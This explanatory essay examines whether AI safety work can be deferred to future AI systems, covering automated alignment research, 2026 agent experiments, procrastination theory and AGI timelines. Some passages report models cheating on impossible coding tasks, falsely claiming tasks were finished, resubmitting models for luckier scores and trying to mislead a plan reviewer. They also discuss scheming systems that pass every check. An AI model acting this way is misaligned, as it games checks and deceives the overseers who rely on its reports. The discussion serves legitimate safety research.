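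Greenblatt would first hand the task to systems only slightly more capable than it requires, and probably not to any that are qualitatively more capable than the best human experts. More capable systems are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. Expert-level systems might already work more than 30 times as fast as people, which would reduce the need for smarter ones. This advice counts against leaving the problem to the smartest mind available, because that mind would be the hardest to trust.

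### When checking is harder than producing

People usually judge research by examining both the work and whoever produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of an employer who reviews a programmer's code. The review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs the programmer has hidden. It may still be enough if the employer has good reason to trust the programmer. The employer often has much less reason to trust an AI system, so the same review provides less assurance.

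AI systems can help people review AI work by splitting a long argument into smaller questions, or by arguing opposite sides while a person judges. It is unclear how difficult a problem these methods can handle. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could assess new research in string theory this way, and human experts may have the same trouble assessing superhuman work.

People can also study how a system behaves on problems they can check. If they can check problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train the system on the first level, see whether it does honest work on the second, and use the result to predict what it will do on the third. They can also examine its internal workings. A scheming system could behave well on every problem people can check, so this method depends on ruling out scheming by other means.

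Checking an AI's work is easiest when the aim is to raise a score. In experimental science it takes more judgement, but experiments and mathematics expose many mistakes. Carlsmith worries most about what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue. In alignment, this includes theories of how AI systems acquire dangerous aims, and the overall case that a particular system is safe. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for checking the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities could reproduce them with the AI's help.

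Commercial pressure may help too. Companies that want AI to cure diseases or design products will also need to check work they don't fully understand, and safety researchers could borrow their methods. But those methods may arrive too late, and a company that gets a product design wrong can usually try again.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl, Irving and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the plan to automate alignment research could fail disastrously even if no AI system is scheming. They point out that somebody eventually has to combine a lot of research into a single estimate of how likely the next system is to be dangerous. Nobody can test that estimate by giving the system a real chance to cause a catastrophe.

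Combining the evidence is difficult because the pieces may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a developer uses five safety tests, each of which misses 10 per cent of dangerous systems. If the misses are independent, all five tests will miss only one dangerous system in 100,000. But if the tests share an assumption that fails for 2 per cent of dangerous systems, causing all five to miss them, the developer will miss about one in 50, even though each test may still miss only 10 per cent overall. That is about 2,000 times the rate the developer would expect if the tests were independent.

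Human researchers make this mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI, because copies of the same system share the same training and may share the same blind spots. Developers also train these systems to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice. Some may be errors that no person would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the system being tested.

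Current systems are unreliable even where people can check them. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks. In another evaluation on such tasks, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29 per cent of samples to have finished. People can catch most such errors now, but this may get harder as the work becomes more difficult to follow.

Scientists have recovered from serious errors of judgement before. In the 19th century, physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. They abandoned the idea only after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. Physicists had decades to correct this error, but a developer who is wrongly confident about a superintelligence may not get another chance.

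Carlsmith, like Bowkis and colleagues, accepts that the final case for safety is partly conceptual and that this is where the difficulty lies. He is more hopeful than they are that large amounts of automated experimental work will make it manageable. Bowkis and colleagues think researchers have made minimal progress on training AI systems to do such hard-to-check tasks reliably. The outcome may depend on whether systems that do good work on problems people can check will also do good work on problems people can't check, which nobody knows yet.

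### How trust passes from one system to the next

A single trustworthy system would not be enough, because developers will keep building more capable ones. In the kind of plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, people first confirm that one system isn't scheming. That system helps them show that the next one isn't either, and so on, with people doing less of the work each time. If each step independently has a 98 per cent chance of going right, the chance that all ten of ten steps go right is about 82 per cent. At 95 per cent each, it falls to about 60 per cent.

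Redwood Research's post gives a reason to hope that the risk will not build up in this way. If the first system is aligned and wise enough, it will try to make its successor more aligned and wiser than itself, so flaws would shrink from one generation to the next. Greenblatt calls systems good enough for this to happen a "Basin of Good Deference".

Suppose the first system's flaws have size 8. After five generations, they shrink to 0.25 if each generation halves them, but grow to about 61 if each generation increases them by 50%. The result depends much less on the size of the original flaws than on whether each system can find and correct the flaws it inherits.

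Nobody has measured which of these is closer to the truth. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how easily people could get a system into it. If they start with a good enough system, he tentatively puts the chance of success above 90 per cent, even with a lead of only about a month over rival projects. His estimate assumes that people have already done the difficult work of producing that first system. The basin also offers little protection against the shared blind spots that worry Bowkis and colleagues, since a system won't correct a flaw it can't detect.

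People could hand over only part of the task at first, leaving experiments to AI and keeping strategic decisions for themselves, or they could let the research run and intervene only when they see a problem. Either approach limits the damage from a bad choice of successor for as long as people can recognise a problem in time. As the systems become faster, companies and governments that keep people involved may fall behind those that don't.

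### The results from 2026

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project from Anthropic and its fellows programme, tested automated safety research by setting agents to fix ten known faults in small AI models. These included deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single chip and shared their results. A separate program scored the models on three to five safety tests whose questions the agents never saw. It disqualified any method that significantly damaged a model's general abilities and gave zero to any method that failed to improve the model on every safety test.

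The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The top method for each fault also improved the model on another test the agents didn't know about, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while each researcher received $150.

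Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. Some of those will have scored well by luck, so the winner probably looks better than it is. The human ideas were also easy to beat on three of the seven faults, where none scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities. In a fairer comparison, the team started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and both sets did about equally well. On problems like these, the agents didn't seem to need an experienced researcher to tell them where to start.

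The team found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight an agent tried to mislead the system that reviewed its plans. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. However, Claude Opus 4.8 made the final decision on what counted as cheating, and the agents ran on the same model. If the judge and the agents shared blind spots, the true figure could be higher.

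The researchers also tried something closer to a chain of successors, in which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best needed only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65 per cent on an automated safety audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the two models were very close in ability, at 156 and 158 on one general index, and the early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet also optimised for the same audit used to measure its success, so the result may overstate how well the model behaves elsewhere.

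These experiments cover the safety work that is easiest to check, where people have already identified a fault and written a test for it. Chen and colleagues point out that agents have no target to work toward when a fault is new or too rare for anyone to have a test. Some faults may appear only when a system works for days at a time, and testing for those will be slow and expensive. The researchers worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than ability. People who delegate this work still have to work out which failures matter and how to measure them.

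The agents also relied on earlier human research. Of their methods for correcting the fault of agreeing with users' false beliefs, 98 per cent built on an approach human researchers published in 2023. When the team removed the initial survey of earlier research, the agents closed 20.7 per cent of the gap to a perfect score instead of 29.4 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference could partly be chance. But if it is real, the agents did better because they could build on work that slower human researchers had already done.

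## Whether deferral is a cop-out

Even if later minds will understand AI risk better, waiting loses nothing essential, and those minds are able and willing to do the planning, somebody still has to notice when it is time to start and then do so. Critics suspect that nobody will. They think "later minds will be smarter" is a cop-out that lets people avoid expensive or frightening work, and that it will sound just as convincing next year.

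### A reason that never runs out

The charge is that deferral would put the work off until it is too late. Suppose people follow the rule "if someone later will be smarter, leave the work to them", and suppose that on every day before the last, someone later will be smarter. Then they have the same reason to wait on each of those days, and the rule lets them start only on the last day.

The philosopher John Pollock described a pure case of deferral in 1983. An immortal woman owns a bottle of wine that gets better every day, forever. On any given day she does better to wait until tomorrow, so she never drinks it, which is the worst outcome. She would have done better to open it on a day picked at random.

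A stopping rule blocks the induction. The woman could decide to drink the wine after a hundred years, and people who defer AI safety work could decide to start when an AI system passes a certain test, or in 2028 if none has passed by then.

A limit on how smart minds can become prevents endless deferral only if some mind reaches it. If later minds attain 90, then 99, then 99.9 per cent of the best possible understanding, there is always someone smarter to wait for, although waiting soon makes almost no difference. To stop waiting, people have to ask how much smarter the next mind will be and what would be lost by waiting for it.

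The risk of delay may have to rise before it outweighs the gain from waiting. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that it becomes too late for the work to help, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it makes the work at least 11 per cent more valuable. If that value grows by 20 per cent a year indefinitely, a steady 10 per cent risk never justifies starting. If the risk rises, work should start once the chance that the next year makes it too late passes about 17 per cent.

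Some people would defer the remaining problems only until an aligned superintelligence can take them over. They need a reason other than its intelligence to stop deferring at that point, because the first aligned superintelligence could expect its own successors to be smarter still. If that were reason enough to wait, it should leave the problems to them.

Probably few people would defend the bare rule if asked. The induction is a problem for anyone whose only reason for waiting is that "they'll be smarter" and who can't say what would end the wait.

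### Four Saturdays

People can also fail to start while sincerely meaning to. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin imagine someone who must spend one of the next four Saturdays writing a report and miss that day's film. The films get better every week, so she gives up more the longer she waits, while the reward for the report stays the same. She also has a present bias, which in this example means that she gives future losses half the weight of immediate ones.

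| Saturday | Film she would miss | Cost of writing the report that day | How the next Saturday's cost feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mediocre | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | Good | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | Great | 8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | Best | 13 | – |

Someone without the bias writes the report on the first Saturday, when the sacrifice is 3. Someone who has the bias and doesn't know it compares 3 today with what feels like 2.5 next week, and goes to the cinema. A week later she compares 5 with what feels like 4, and goes again. She does the same on the third Saturday, each time believing she will write the report the following week, and has to write it on the fourth, when the sacrifice is 13.

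Someone who knows about her bias works backwards. She can see that on the third Saturday she would put the report off until the last. So on the second Saturday her real choice is between 5 now and 13 later, which feels like 6.5, and she writes the report then. Because she can predict this, she puts it off on the first Saturday and loses only one week.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that even a tiny bias can badly harm people who are unaware of it. Suppose future work feels only 5 per cent smaller than it is, and a job grows by 5 per cent every week. Doing it next week always feels like slightly less work than doing it today, so an unaware person keeps waiting. After a year, a job that would have taken one hour takes more than twelve. Someone who knew they had this bias would wait a week at most, because a longer delay would feel worse than doing the job now.

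The economist George Akerlof had made a similar point in *Procrastination and Obedience* (1991), arguing that a series of decisions can cause a large loss even when each one causes only a small loss. His example was a box that another economist, Joseph Stiglitz, had left with him in India. Akerlof thought sending it would take a day's work, and every morning for more than eight months he decided to do it the next day. He also argued that people tend to filter out information that contradicts a course they have already taken, and he thought organisations should keep supplying such information.

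In the Saturday example, the person knows which Saturday is the last, and she has to write the report then. Nobody knows the last date for useful work on AI safety, and nobody is certain to do the work when that date comes. A government that puts the work off each year because it expects next year's experts to do it better may therefore never do it.

Knowing that they procrastinate can also make people start too soon. In another of O'Donoghue and Rabin's examples, a student can write a better paper on Saturday than on Friday night. But she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday, when she would have to miss the football match she most wants to watch. So she writes a worse paper on Friday. People who doubt that later governments or companies will act may have a similar reason to do safety work early, even if they accept that the same work would be better if done later.

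### The self-torturer

A person can also reach a terrible result without any bias towards the present. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man wearing a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its settings run from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between adjacent settings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), he may try all the settings once a week, but then he must either return to his current setting or move up by one for $10,000. He can never permanently go back down.

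Every week the extra money seems to come with no extra pain, so he moves up a setting. After a thousand weeks, or about 19 years, he has $10 million and is in excruciating pain that no amount of money could make worthwhile. His preferences form a loop, because he prefers each setting to the one below it but also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000.

Quinn thought most people resemble this man in some way, since one more bite never makes anyone look fatter but many bites do. Chrisoula Andreou (2008), in *Addiction, procrastination, and failure points in decision-making systems*, applies the idea to procrastination. Her smoker would always rather quit after one more cigarette, but would also rather quit after a few than after a great many. Similarly, an AI company might always prefer to release one more product before it moves its best engineers to safety research, because one release makes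 no visible difference to the danger, even though fifty might.

Philosophers disagree about where the self-torturer goes wrong, or whether he does. In *Intransitive Preferences, Vagueness, and the Structure of Procrastination* (2010), Duncan MacIntosh denies that it is irrational to have the self-torturer's preferences or to act on them. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman start from what they call vague projects, which people don't complete at any definite moment. Staying healthy and making AI safe are both vague projects. Someone with such a project must do enough to achieve it, even if no single day's delay would ruin it.

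Another answer is that if a thousand steps lead to agony, they must make things worse on average, even if the man can't feel any one of them. People could apply this to AI by assigning each delay its share of the total added risk. If ten years of delay would raise the chance of catastrophe by 12 percentage points, a month's delay would raise it by a tenth of a point on average, and people could compare that with what they gain by waiting a month. But nobody has a reliable figure for the total.

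Andreou advises adopting a plan with bright lines, which doesn't depend on such a figure. The self-torturer could decide in advance to stop at setting 100. But when he gets there, he can truthfully say that 101 would feel no different. A bright line is always somewhat arbitrary, so it is easy to argue for crossing it once.

### Making someone else pay

The self-torturer suffers the pain himself, but some people can leave the suffering to others. *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2011), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's book about climate change, describes a series of generations, each of which can enjoy benefits now and leave most of the harm to later ones. Almost every generation would be better off if they all held back. But each does better for itself by not holding back, whatever the others do, and the first generation gains nothing from restraint. People who live at the same time can sometimes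 solve this kind of problem by making a deal and punishing anyone who breaks it, but generations that never meet can't do either.

Gardiner also thinks people who benefit from delay will be tempted to find convenient reasons for it. He calls this moral corruption, and his examples include complacency, selective attention and unreasonable doubt. He illustrates it with Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*, where John Dashwood promises his dying father to look after his stepmother and half-sisters. Dashwood means to give the sisters £3,000. His wife persuades him that half would be generous, then that an allowance for their mother might be better, then that an occasional £50 would do. He finally decides to help them move house and send them some fish and game. Each reduction comes with a plausible reason, and Dashwood never decides to break his promise.

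Even preparation can serve as an excuse. Gardiner criticises the argument that people should research ways to cool the planet artificially so that a later generation can use them in an emergency. A generation that funds some of this research but doesn't cut its emissions may feel it has done its duty, although it has done little to prevent the emergency. A developer that publishes a few safety papers but leaves the hard problems to a future AI could be open to the same criticism.

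Gardiner's account fits AI badly if superintelligence is close. If it arrives in two or three years, most people who put off the work will be alive to suffer the consequences, so they have a selfish reason to be careful. They can also bargain with each other.

But people who create a risk and are exposed to it themselves don't necessarily bear all of the harm. Suppose each of a company's hundred owners would gain $100 million if it skipped six months of safety work, and that skipping it would add one percentage point to the chance that everyone dies. Some people would accept that trade, but the other eight billion people would face the same added risk and gain much less. The expected number of deaths would rise by 80 million, and most of that harm would fall on other people who are alive now. Similarly, a minister who will leave office in two years can leave a danger four years away to her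 successor.

If superintelligence is many decades off, Gardiner's account fits much better, because most of those who benefit from delay will be dead before the danger arrives. But the honest case for waiting is also strongest then, since savings have more time to grow and researchers have more time to learn what kind of system they will face. People are therefore most tempted to make excuses when waiting is most likely to be right, so we can infer little about their reasons from their willingness to wait.

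### Experiments with deadlines

People who know they procrastinate might be able to bind themselves in advance. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch tested this in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). On a course for executives at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 99 participants had to write three short papers. One class of 48 received evenly spaced deadlines. The other 51 chose their own binding deadlines near the start of the course and would lose 1 per cent of the grade for each day a paper was late.

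Students gained nothing by choosing an early deadline, since they could always hand in a paper before it was due. A student with perfect self-control would have chosen the last day for all three. Most chose earlier dates for at least some papers, which suggests that they expected to put the work off. Grades in the class that chose its own deadlines averaged about 86, compared with 89 in the class with fixed deadlines. But the researchers compared two whole classes, which might have differed in other ways.

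In a second experiment, Ariely and Wertenbroch randomly divided 60 students into three groups. Each student had three weeks to proofread three texts, and earned 10 cents for every error found but lost $1 for each day of delay. Students given a deadline every week found about 136 errors on average. Those who set their own deadlines found 104, and those who had only a final deadline found 70. Setting their own deadlines seemed to help students, though less than being given weekly ones.

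Later experiments have been less encouraging, and the evidence that people want to bind themselves is better than the evidence that it works. Nicholas Burger, Gary Charness and John Lynham (2011) paid students to study for 75 hours over five weeks and found no sign that weekly targets helped them finish. Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman (2020) found that many students wanted to set themselves deadlines, but that the deadlines did not make them more likely to complete their tasks.

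The type of penalty may matter. In *Incentives for procrastinators* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin consider an employer who doesn't know how hard a task will be for the worker, and find that the best scheme for procrastinators usually punishes delay more heavily as time passes. *Procrastination and the Extended Will* (2009), by Joseph Heath and Joel Anderson, argues that people who keep procrastination in check rely on social supports as well as inner strength.

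Proofreading is very different from AI policy. The students had a familiar task and a known final date, and they couldn't cancel their deadlines once they had set them. A company that sets a date for its own safety work can usually move it, so an outside body that can object to a change may matter more than the date.

### Motives on both sides

Andreou defines procrastination as putting off something that one should do promptly, given one's aims and information. Someone who has good evidence that safety work will be far more useful in five years is therefore not procrastinating by waiting, even if waiting is convenient. An argument for waiting can also be sound when the person making it has a suspect motive, just as a dentist who makes money from fillings can be right that a patient needs one.

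Motives matter more when nobody can check the argument. Anyone can examine Hanson's claim that people have usually controlled past technologies by knowing in detail how they worked. But if a company says that its future AI will solve safety problems, outsiders have to rely largely on the company's judgement, and they can reasonably ask what it gains by saying so.

Laziness seems unlikely to explain Hanson's position. He has argued for it over many years, and wrote on Overcoming Bias that he feels he should periodically explain his reasoning again and ask others to show him what he is missing. He also noted that advocates of work on AI risk have far more resources than sceptics.

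Advocates of planning now have interests of their own. Some earn their living from AI safety, and a researcher who has spent ten years on a danger may find it hard to conclude that the work could have waited. AI companies may benefit when people believe their products are powerful enough to be dangerous. In *SSC Discussion*, a forum thread about Scott Alexander's 2015 blog post arguing for starting safety research at once, one reader summed up the post as "I am stumping for my friends." When another reader asked whether this meant Alexander didn't believe his own argument, the critic said no, but thought people underestimate how much friends influence sincere beliefs.

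That may be true, but it applies equally to sceptics and their friends, and it doesn't show where Alexander's argument fails. He was frank about its weakest parts. He was more than 95 per cent confident that AI would eventually become far more capable than people and that human survival would then depend on its goals, but only about 50 per cent confident that useful research was already possible and that people should therefore probably start it.

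Present bias tends to make people put off tasks that are unpleasant now, but start too early on ones that are rewarding now. O'Donoghue and Rabin also consider someone who has a coupon for one film in the same four weeks. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her, in that order, so she would do best to wait for the last. If she has the bias but doesn't know it, she gives in on the third Saturday. If she does know it, she expects to give in before the last film anyway, so she uses the coupon on the mediocre film in the first week.

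A researcher who enjoys safety work and gets a salary and status from it has reasons to start now even if the work isn't urgent, so her eagerness is weak evidence that it is. A company may have the opposite incentive, because safety work costs money now and brings most of its benefits later, while launching a new system brings revenue at once. The same bias toward immediate rewards could therefore lead the company to test too late and launch too soon.

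### Marks of honest deferral

People can examine the plan instead of guessing at motives. Someone who really intends the work to happen later will usually have made several arrangements, each preventing one of the failures above.

A plan to defer needs to name in advance an observable event after which the work must start. Otherwise, the same argument for waiting can be repeated indefinitely. The plan also needs to name a successor, because if nobody is responsible for the work, the deferral is hard to tell from neglect.

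People who defer should also set resources aside. A generation that spends the money itself and leaves the problem to its descendants is passing on the cost, even if it says they will be wiser. Setting resources aside also makes a promise more credible, because the people making it give something up now. Finally, the plan should include present work that keeps the later choice open, such as maintaining records or preventing irreversible steps.

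A plan can have these marks and still be unwise, because someone could choose a trigger that comes too late or a successor who can't do the job. People who lack the marks aren't necessarily dishonest, either. A nurse who thinks that AI safety can wait has no duty to set up a fund. The marks are a fairer test of people who could do the work now, or pay for it, and have decided not to.

Hanson's position holds up fairly well. He would wait only until people can see in detail how AI systems do concrete tasks, so the induction towards endless deferral doesn't apply to his argument. But he doesn't say how much detail is enough, so his condition can't yet be used to decide when to start. Anyone who still relies on his argument should either support some research on controlling today's systems or say what they are waiting to see.

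He also has successors in mind, namely the firms that build and use AI systems, their owners and their insurers. They have good reasons to prevent ordinary failures, but they are less convincing as successors when the risk is a catastrophe that kills everyone, because no insurer could pay for it and no owner would be left to file a claim.

Resources are the weakest part of the case for deferral. Hanson says that money invested now will pay for more analysis later, but ordinary investment doesn't commit anyone to spend the returns on AI safety. A foundation that cited Hanson and then spent the money on something else would have deferred the work without providing for it. A foundation that accepted his reasoning could avoid this by putting $10 million into a fund that may pay only for AI safety research, and publishing the conditions for spending it.

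For now, he would have a few people watch for problems, and he does not object to small-budget groups exploring unlikely scenarios. This approach is useful if AI improves gradually, but it would do much less to keep choices open in the sudden scenario he considers implausible.

OpenAI's 2023 superalignment plan looked better on paper because it named a successor, promised the team a share of the company's computing power and set a four-year deadline. The team also did relevant work right away, including an experiment in which a weak AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence.

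The plan had a gap even as written, because the company set a target date for solving the problem but did not commit to stopping or slowing down if the team missed it. It said only that it hoped the findings would help people plan in that case.

The arrangements also lasted less than a year. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, more than three years before its deadline. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported a few days later, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received its promised share of computing power.

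OpenAI may have been sincere when it made the promise in 2023. Its priorities could have changed later, or its managers could have postponed the team's requests one at a time, each for a respectable reason. Outsiders couldn't tell which happened, because OpenAI didn't publish how much computing power the team received. Nobody outside the company could make it keep the promise either.

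## Deciding when the moment to act has come

A plan to delay work until some event happens can fail because nobody recognises the event or because it comes too late to finish the work. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that people waiting for a clear sign that advanced AI was near would never get one.

### Smoke under the door

Yudkowsky was answering researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, was too distant for useful safety work. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most kinds of intellectual work. He thought outsiders might see little sign of its approach, and that people could dispute any signs that did appear until AGI existed. He compared such signs to smoke coming under a door, and said people had no equivalent of a fire alarm. In his view, an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it empties a building because everyone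 knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He relied on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire, and smoke soon began to pour into the room from a vent. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported it within about two minutes, according to Gizmodo's *Watch People Try To Act Cool In A Room Filling With Smoke*. Other students sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, and only one in ten of these students reported it. The rest rubbed their eyes and waved the smoke away from their faces.

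Latané and Darley also put three ordinary students in the room together. If each had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, the chance of at least one reporting it would have been 1 − 0.25³, or about 98 per cent. According to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, someone reported it in only three of the eight groups. Eight groups is a small sample, but a result that low would have been extremely unlikely if the true rate were 98 per cent.

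The students who stayed put said afterwards that they had decided there was no fire. They thought the smoke was steam, air-conditioning vapour, or smog meant to imitate a city, and two thought it was a gas to make them answer truthfully. Nearly all claimed to have paid little attention to the others. Yudkowsky thinks such people are afraid of looking silly and mistake that fear for doubt about the fire. His test for anyone who feels too unsure to act on an even chance of AGI within some number of years is to imagine that everyone on Earth gave the same estimate and thought it proper to act on it. If acting now feels much easier, he concludes that the uncertain date was not what held them back.

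### Experts who missed it

Yudkowsky argued that experts may not provide a warning, because a new technology often looks decades away to them until just before it arrives. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. Ernest Rutherford dismissed useful energy from the atom as "moonshine" in 1933, the year Szilárd began thinking about chain reactions. Enrico Fermi thought in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was very unlikely, but he ran one in 1942.

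Yudkowsky said that progress depends on whoever knows the most, while most forecasters judge it by how hard the work seems to them with current tools. He thought one graduate student in 2017 could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. People at the frontier don't notice how much easier the work has become, because they are always paid to work on what is barely possible.

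At one conference he asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was that no robot would empty a dishwasher without breaking the plates. The other was that no system would score 80 per cent on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. At the time, the best systems scored 50 to 60 per cent. The Winograd prediction held for two years, but by the end of 2019 the best systems scored about 90 per cent.

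Survey forecasts were unsteady too. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave an even chance that machines could take over every occupation within 121 years. A random subset was asked about every task instead of every occupation, and their combined answers gave an even chance within 44 years.

The historical examples don't fully support Yudkowsky's argument. He picked cases where experts were wrong, and, as he acknowledged, people also said that flight was decades away when it really was. Fermi's forecast was also better than it sounds. By Szilárd's account, when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant by a remote possibility, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Fermi's estimate of the danger was reasonable, but he was wrong to think it too low to act on.

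### Alarms that people ignore

Grace (2021) doubted that alarms work as Yudkowsky described, even for fires. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though a smoke alarm also rang. In another filmed test, people who heard a fire alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do. When a Woolworths in Manchester burned in 1979, ten people died in its restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

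Grace suspects that fire alarms mostly work by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, or giving a university an excuse to order everyone outside. Without such pressure, someone asks whether anyone else can smell burning, another person gets up to look, and the group becomes more or less worried. Once one person leaves, it is less embarrassing for others to follow. She thinks concern about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA grew this way, with no single moment that convinced everybody.

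Grace also rejects the step from "there will never be an alarm" to "act now". The lack of an alarm is not evidence of a fire, and someone who has looked at the evidence on AI and found it weak has no reason to change their mind just because nothing will ever settle the matter for everyone. Grace thinks they should keep looking at the evidence and allow for the fact that people dislike seeming frightened.

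A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms*, a forum copy of Grace's essay, said there is very little evidence of people coordinating well before a disaster, and asked how COVID-19 became so bad if concern normally builds in time. The ozone layer supports Grace's view better. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases might destroy it, and governments agreed to limit those gases in 1987. But concern can build steadily and sensibly, as it did over those 13 years, and still be too slow for AI.

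It is also uncertain whether embarrassment explains the smoke experiment. In an earlier study, Darley and Latané let students overhear someone apparently having a seizure in another room. Students who believed that others could hear it too were slower to help, even though the others couldn't see how they reacted.

Later research is more favourable to groups. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis in which the bystander effect disappeared in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others could even make people more likely to step in. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* reports that cameras in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa recorded a bystander intervening in just over 90 per cent of incidents of public aggression. However, a street fight is much harder to explain away than smoke, and AI risk is more like the smoke. Those studies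 also count it as a success if a single person steps in. Many individuals have already raised concerns about AI, but the measures they want usually require whole governments and companies to act.

### Warning and lead time

Suppose that an unmistakable warning does come, W years before superintelligence arrives in year A. A measure with a lead time of L years, begun at the warning, will be ready in year

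A − W + L,

which is L − W years too late. The arrival date drops out. With two years' warning and a lead time of five years, the measure is three years late whether superintelligence arrives in 2030 or in 2090.

A sceptic who thinks superintelligence is sixty years away can't justify putting off planning on that basis alone. She must also either know the date well enough to schedule the work without waiting for a warning, or expect at least five years of clear warning plus however long people take to believe it. If a parliament spends a year arguing about whether the warning is genuine, a measure that would have been three years late will be four years late.

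Careful monitoring may provide an earlier warning, and preparation can shorten the time needed to respond. A government that has already drafted a law, trained inspectors and decided who is in charge might need one year to act after the warning instead of five. Somebody has to do this work before the warning comes, so even a policy of waiting for a sign requires some planning now.

A warning can justify acting even if it is uncertain. People leave buildings for alarms that are usually false because leaving takes only a few minutes. If a precaution costs $1 billion and would prevent a loss of $50 billion, it is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 2 per cent. More expensive measures need better evidence, so the same warning may justify more testing but be far too weak to justify halting an industry.

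### Forecasts that disagree

Current forecasts differ widely. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026) compares several, including his own and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports much later dates from the institute's expert panel. The last column below subtracts a five-year lead time from each median.

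| Forecast | Event | Median | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2025 |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and doubles the speed of scientific and technological progress | 2038 | 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 | 2045 |

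These forecasts are for different events, so some of the disagreement is about definitions. The institute's event is demanding, and its date depends on when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median of 2050 also assumes that they will agree by 2100, which the typical expert considered 80 per cent likely. The institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

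The dates in the last column are a poor guide to when to start. A median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, so someone who trusts Ord's forecast and begins in 2033 has an even chance of being late. Beginning now lowers that chance to about one in five. On Kokotajlo's forecast, a five-year project will probably be late even if it begins now, which is a reason to choose measures that take a year or two.

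### Ord on planning without a date

Ord thinks the disagreement among well-informed people should leave everyone very unsure about when transformative AI will arrive. He puts an 80 per cent chance on it arriving between 3 and 100 years from now. Kokotajlo has a reputation for short timelines, but his forecast is broad too. His most likely year is 2028, yet he gives only a 27 per cent chance that the event will have happened by then. He gives 28 per cent to the current presidential term, 35 per cent to the next, 13 per cent to the one after that and 24 per cent to everything later. Ord imagines explaining this to an official, who concludes that the forecasters have no idea when it will happen, and he thinks that is a pretty good summary.

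Ord thinks officials tend to make one of two mistakes when they hear that the timing of advanced AI is uncertain. Some pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who learns that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and does nothing because it probably won't. Others wait for the uncertainty to clear. Ord expects it to last until events are already under way, when only the bluntest and least effective responses will be left.

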